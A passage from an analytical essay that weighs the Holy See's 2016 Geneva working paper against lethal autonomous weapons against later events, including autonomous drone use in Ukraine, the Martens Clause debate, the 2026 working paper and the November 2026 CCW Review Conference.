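The mission's remaining objections are largely predictions, and ten years later some can be compared with events. It expected an arms race because computing improves quickly, and cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. It argued that the faster a military technology can improve, the more each side gains by getting the next innovation first, and the less likely the balance between them is to settle.

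This prediction has held up best. About two years before July 2026, a Ukrainian unit tested drones that found and attacked targets by themselves after launch. The drones killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck, according to Toggweiler's *Ukraine*. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) attributes the account to Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer who spoke to *New Scientist*. Russia's Zaporizhzhia drone attack came later. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, and *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) describes them as the first documented civilian deaths from such a system.

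The two armies are plainly competing, though fast chips are only part of the reason. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) blames battlefield incentives and fears that they will completely replace human targeting. One such incentive is jamming, since a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy blocks the signal. How far the race has spread is less clear. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) lists deployments in Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars as well as Ukraine, but he counts drones in general as autonomous weapons, and most drones still have pilots.

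The mission argued that complex systems are always vulnerable to hacking, and that no one should use such destructive machines if malicious groups might take them over. Piloted drones are vulnerable too, and in one respect more so, because hackers can get in through the radio link, which an autonomous drone can do without. This is a difficulty for the mission, because its own test of control requires that a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time, and for a distant weapon that usually requires a link. Autonomy does make it more dangerous if someone tampers with the software before launch, because there is no pilot to notice that the drone is flying the wrong way.

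The mission also feared that terrorists would recover these weapons, and it called robot technology "relatively accessible". The technology does look accessible, which makes the fear about recovered weapons less important. The chips in the Russian drones came from Nvidia, which does not sell them in Russia. They cost a few thousand Norwegian kroner, or some hundreds of dollars, and are easy to buy from other shops, Tu.no reports. Owuamanam says that armed drones have spread from fewer than ten countries in 2010 to more than forty, and that over 65 non-state armed groups have some kind of drone. These figures do not show how many groups have autonomous weapons, but they suggest that a group wanting one could add a cheap computer to a drone it already owns, without having to recover someone else's weapon.

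On the effect on civilians, the mission cited Pope Paul VI, who told the United Nations in 1965 that modern weapons "create nightmares, distrust, dark resolutions" even before they claim victims. The 2015 paper gives two historical examples: the Stuka, a German dive bomber whose siren terrified civilians, and the V1 flying bomb, whose engine people listened for in dread. Both show that a weapon can psychologically harm people it doesn't kill. However, the Stuka had a pilot and the V1 flew on a preset course, so neither shows that people suffer more when a machine selects the target. After the July attack, the head of air defence in Zaporizhzhia said that within a few years "we will live in a 'Terminator' film", but that is one official's prediction, and civilians in the city have had piloted drones and missiles to fear for years.

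The mission began its argument about trust by quoting the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. The council said that peace "must be born of mutual trust between nations" rather than from the terror of weapons. The mission then asked whether a nation could trust another that could watch it constantly and strike it with robots at no risk to itself. A government might ask the same about a neighbour with piloted drones or long-range missiles.

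A version of this argument applies specifically to autonomy, although the mission did not make it. Bo notes that armed forces could modify some systems in which a human approves each target so that they no longer need approval. The drones would look the same from outside, so a rival could not easily tell whether a person was still making the decisions, and in a crisis it might assume that no one was.

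Finally, the mission warned that accumulating robotic weapons could become an incitement to war. The reason Tomasi had given in 2014 was that a government faces less political opposition at home to a war in which none of its soldiers die, though he accepted that protecting one's own troops is legitimate. Abi Ghanem and Saldi added that robots would not simply fight other robots, because each side looks for its enemy's weak point, which is always human life. The war in Ukraine can't be used to test the prediction about starting wars, since Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022 with a conventional army and the autonomous drones came later. Owuamanam reports that the UN General Assembly's latest resolution on these weapons also warns of lower thresholds for using force, but this shows only that more governments share the forecast.

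Mauri makes a more basic criticism of Jurkovič's April 2016 speech, which concentrated on this kind of argument. Whether a weapon makes war more likely does not settle whether it is wrong for a machine to kill a particular person. A country may be right to defend itself and still do wrong by letting a machine choose whom to kill. The criticism matters if the aim is to show that autonomous killing is wrong in itself, but it matters less for a treaty, because governments can reasonably ban a weapon for its overall effects even if some uses would be harmless.

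### Do advanced weapons bring peace?

Near the end of the paper, the mission gave one more ground surprising prominence. It wrote that the refusal of LAWS "must be based" on their inability to provide a lasting solution to today's conflicts. The mission argued that since the 1950s sophisticated weapons had never settled a conflict with a determined group that knew its own terrain, and that they do not stop terrorists who use simple methods and are willing to die. In its view, justice, respect for human and minority rights, political participation and development would defeat terrorism.

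The claim that autonomous weapons do not settle conflicts may be good advice about terrorism, but it is a weak argument for a ban. It applies equally to fighter jets, piloted drones and even body armour, which no one wants to prohibit. At most, it removes one possible excuse for building autonomous weapons, that they would make people safe from terrorism.

The mission's contrast between sophisticated armies and attackers with simple methods fits poorly with its warning that terrorists might acquire these weapons. If the technology is as accessible as the mission said, both sides will have it. The mission also warned that companies might push the development of such weapons for profit rather than for real defence needs, which is easier to support. Owuamanam puts investment in autonomous-weapons start-ups at more than 146 billion US dollars in the first five months of 2026, already above the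 record for any full year. However, large investment does not prove that the need is false, and in Ukraine the need is clearly real.

The mission was writing about terrorism, urban warfare and conflicts between unequal opponents, which it considered the most widespread wars of its time. The war in Ukraine is between two states with large armies, and Ukraine is developing autonomous drones to hold off an invasion. Its government can accept everything the mission said about lasting peace and still want the drones, because it needs them to avoid losing.

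## How was the paper received, and how has the Holy See reused its case?

Support for the ban the Holy See wanted grew slightly at the April 2016 meeting, though probably not because of its paper. Ninety-four countries attended, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2016). Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua endorsed a ban, raising the number of supporters from nine to 14. The 14 included none of the Security Council's five permanent members. Costa Rica cited the ban on blinding lasers, the precedent Jurkovič had left out of his speech.

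No record of the general debate or the session on definitions shows a government answering the Holy See's paper. Poland used the Holy See's adjective when it called significant human control a "prerequisite", but nothing suggests that it took the word from the Holy See. Canada, France, Japan and Switzerland had also sent papers at the chair's request, and the Swiss one drew replies. Switzerland proposed to define the weapons by the tasks they take over from people, and thought it premature to say which systems were unacceptable. New Zealand endorsed this approach, Canada praised it, and Russia, which declined to offer its own definition, recommended discussing the Swiss one.

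The Swiss paper was probably easier to use because a government could accept its definition without accepting a ban, whereas the Holy See had offered its test of control and its demand for prohibition together. Britain told the meeting that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define".

In the US opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) supported further talks but wanted them to improve understanding of the weapons "rather than trying to decide possible outcomes". He preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" to meaningful human control, because people shape a weapon throughout its development and use, not only when it engages a target. The Holy See mission's test applies to the weapon's operation and requires that someone can switch off the autonomous mode at any time.

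By Friday the participants had agreed to recommend that the December conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body open to all states, to explore "possible recommendations on options". The group's proposed topics included ethics, arms races and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, all of which the mission had raised. This overlap is poor evidence that the paper influenced anyone, because Biontino said that the draft drew on discussions from the previous year and the first day, and Wareham records that most states already supported a GGE on the first day, with none against. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the GGE, which gave the talks formal status but no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

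### Can the Martens Clause give the moral case legal force?

Mauri read the paper more closely. He adopted its notion of control and then asked what legal force the Holy See's moral case has. In his example, an autonomous weapon kills an enemy combatant without breaking any rule. A government can answer the Holy See's moral objection by saying the killing was legal.

Mauri tried to bridge this gap with the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under the clause, when no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles derived from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The CCW's preamble repeats the clause. If letting a machine choose whom to kill offends humanity or public conscience, the clause might make that a legal matter even though no treaty mentions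 such weapons.

Mauri thinks the Holy See is particularly well placed to argue for re-examining the clause. Catholic thought has a long natural-law tradition, which holds that some acts are wrong regardless of what governments have agreed, whereas many international lawyers recognize as law only what states have accepted.

Lawyers dispute whether the Martens Clause can prohibit a weapon by itself. On a cautious reading, it means only that a weapon is not lawful just because no treaty bans it, since custom and the general rules still apply. Some lawyers go further and use humanity to interpret unclear rules. Neither reading gives a court grounds to condemn a strike that complies with clear rules. To do that, the court would have to treat humanity and public conscience as sources of law in their own right.

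The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Britain argued that the Martens Clause does not make a weapon illegal on its own, and that the prohibition must come from customary law. The court confirmed that the clause still applies and called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in existing law. If the clause did not outlaw nuclear weapons, it seems unlikely to outlaw a drone that kills one combatant.

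The clause matters most in arguing with governments that think existing law is enough, as Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey said it was in April 2016. Governments ready to negotiate a ban don't need the clause, because they can simply agree to prohibit a weapon on moral grounds.

### From the 2016 paper to the encyclical

The Holy See began to strengthen the weakest part of its case at the GGE's first session in November 2017. The 2016 paper had objected to delegating life-and-death decisions in a single subordinate clause, and the mission now supported that objection by arguing that a person is only data to a machine. Further statements followed in 2018 and in March 2019. The mission alluded to the Martens Clause in April 2018 and named it that August, though the Philippines had already invoked the clause's principles of humanity and public conscience at the CCW in 2016.

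The Holy See kept arguing for early action for a while after 2016. The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official* reports a speech, apparently from November 2018, in which the Holy See's archbishop in Geneva urged governments to prohibit the weapons before they became a reality. By August 2021 the mission was discussing a more immediate danger. In a statement quoted by Catholic Review, it warned about "swarms of 'kamikaze' mini drones" over cities, which might misidentify targets because of an unnoticed bias learned from limited data. This danger is more ordinary and more likely than the one raised in the 2016 paper, a robot that redefines its own objectives.

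In 2021 the mission called for "meaningful human control", according to Catholic News Agency, whereas the 2016 paper had used the word "significant". Its working paper for the Sixth Review Conference that December, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, was titled "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". Zengarini reported in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) that the Holy See wanted a legally binding instrument and was disappointed that the GGE had made so little progress towards negotiating one.

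In the same year, the Holy See proposed an international organization for AI. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) describes a body that would supervise the development of autonomous weapons, while The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023) describes one that would help countries exchange technology for peaceful uses. One organization could do both, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, but supervision would be harder because software is much easier to hide from inspectors than uranium.

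The Holy See made a larger addition to its case by calling for a moratorium. In September 2023 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, its foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly for a pause on the weapons while governments negotiated an agreement. In June 2024 Pope Francis urged G7 leaders to reconsider developing the weapons and to ban their use. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, by then head of the Geneva mission, also repeated the call for a moratorium that year.

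The Holy See also returned to public conscience in the text of Balestrero's 2024 statement, citing a conference in Vienna that April, and others like it, as signs of an "ever-growing 'conscience publique'" that nobody could ignore. This is weak evidence of public conscience under the Martens Clause, because people who attend conferences on regulating autonomous weapons tend to favour regulating them.

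Governments would have to say which weapons a moratorium covers, even though a pause sounds easier to agree on than a ban. In an April 2016 speech, the Netherlands had rejected weapons without meaningful human control but refused to support a moratorium. The Holy See kept asking for a permanent ban as well as a moratorium, and welcomed the UN Secretary-General's recommendation of a treaty by 2026 against lethal autonomous weapons that operate "without human control or supervision". That wording is close to the 2016 paper's definition.

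In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into their planning, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). The following month Monsignor Daniel Pacho renewed the Holy See's call for a moratorium on developing AI weapons at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating forum in Geneva.

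Pope Leo XIV then took up AI in an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May 2026, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Holy See's diplomats could now cite a pope's call to stop the technological arms race.

Leo himself made the link with Geneva on 30 October, when he said that AI must be "disarmed" and appealed to the states about to meet there. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he also said a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences people cannot adequately foresee or control. Leo was asking for AI in general to have the predictability that the mission had asked for in armed robots ten years earlier.

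### The November 2026 working paper

The Holy See addressed its new working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW and dated it 19 November 2026, the fourth day of a conference due to last five. It had dated its 2016 paper four days before that year's meeting opened. By the time of the new paper, delegations had been working for weeks from the GGE's final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, that report contained elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the new paper probably came too late to change much.

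| Point | 2016 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons to prohibit | Lethal autonomous weapons in general | Those that target people or can be expected to cause accidental casualties |
| Other autonomous weapons | No separate rules | Regulation |
| Until there is a treaty | Caution in research and development | A moratorium on development and use |
| Human control | "Significant", with three conditions | "Effective, self-aware and responsible" |
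| Why machines cannot apply the law | Proportionality involves unquantifiable concepts | Moral judgement requires conscience and other human qualities |
| Danger between states | An arms race and loss of trust | Rapid escalation when opposing algorithms interact |
| New institution | None | An international AI organization |

The narrower prohibition is the most important change, and it largely resolves the tension between the 2016 paper's general ban and its test of control. Under it, governments would regulate the ship gun, because it fires at missiles and not people, but would prohibit a drone that searches a city for anyone who looks like a combatant.

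This also makes the request fit the best argument for it, the objection that nobody has considered the person who dies. That objection applies only to weapons that select people, and the Holy See now seeks a specific prohibition mainly for those. The ICRC had already made a similar distinction in 2021, when it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and regulating the rest. In August 2026 its president and the UN Secretary-General called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, in a joint statement that Silverman quotes.

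The wording on casualties is harder to apply. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes it as weapons "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". "Expected" is a better threshold than the 2015 paper's "possible" loss of control, but "accidental" is unclear. If it includes civilian deaths that proportionality allows, an autonomous weapon could not attack an ammunition truck beside a block of flats even when a pilot lawfully could.

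The Holy See may want that, since it denies that machines can weigh those deaths. If "accidental" covers only mistakes, such as hitting a bus instead of a tank, the ban would be much looser, and negotiators would have to decide how many mistakes make a casualty "expected". Tanks also have crews, so a weapon that hunts for tanks arguably targets the people inside them.

The Holy See now makes a stronger argument about the law of war. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) quotes its claim that machines "can make only calculations", whereas moral judgement involves "conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people". Improvements in software would not undermine this claim, but a commander with a conscience could still decide to launch the weapon.

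The Holy See has also extended the argument from proportionality to distinction. InfoVaticana reports that in the new paper, the Holy See argues that both rules require human virtues that no machine can exercise.

The 2026 paper's description of human control closely follows Leo's remarks of 30 October, when he asked for oversight that was "effective, informed, and responsible". The paper has "self-aware" in place of "informed", perhaps because both translate the same Italian word. The new adjectives concern the state of mind of the person in charge. An operator with an off switch, a known environment and a predictable weapon could pass the 2016 test without paying attention to any of them. The new wording would exclude that operator, and perhaps also an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds. However, an inspector can check for an off switch more easily than for self-awareness.

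The Holy See still uses some of its 2016 arguments in a new form. The point about psychological distance has become a claim that handing lethal decisions to AI separates decision-makers from the "human cost of conflicts". The Holy See also argues that rebuilding after a war depends partly on how the two sides fought, which gives a practical reason for its earlier concern with reconciliation. The distance argument still applies to piloted drones and artillery.

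The warning about escalation does depend on autonomy. The Holy See fears that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could set off an escalation that nobody controls. One drone might treat another's evasive turn as an attack and fire, prompting a third to respond before any officer knew what had happened. In a comparable event in financial markets, the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped US share prices to plunge and largely recover in little more than half an hour, but an army can't reverse its losses.

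The moratorium would be a much heavier demand now than in 2016, when governments agreed that the weapons did not exist. Ukraine would have to stop developing autonomous drones during an invasion and trust Russia to do the same, although the two sides could hardly verify compliance by looking at a drone from the outside. The Holy See did not question the right to armed defence. InfoVaticana notes that Cardinal Michael Czerny said in the same week that Leo considers just-war theory superseded, but the working paper does not address that dispute and bases its case on international humanitarian law.

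### The result in Geneva

Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda on the first day, 16 November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

The parties agreed on the morning of Saturday 21 November, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. They decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026), and gave themselves two more years to do it. They did not settle whether the instrument would be binding, so a government that dislikes the result can contest its legal status at a later CCW meeting.

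The Holy See did not get the treaty negotiations it wanted, and governments did not agree to restrain themselves in the meantime. The full headline of ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds "but no firm commitment to rein them in". However, the parties now have to draft an instrument, whereas in 2016 they had asked the GGE only to look for options. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, blamed the consensus rule for "an empty agreement". A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".
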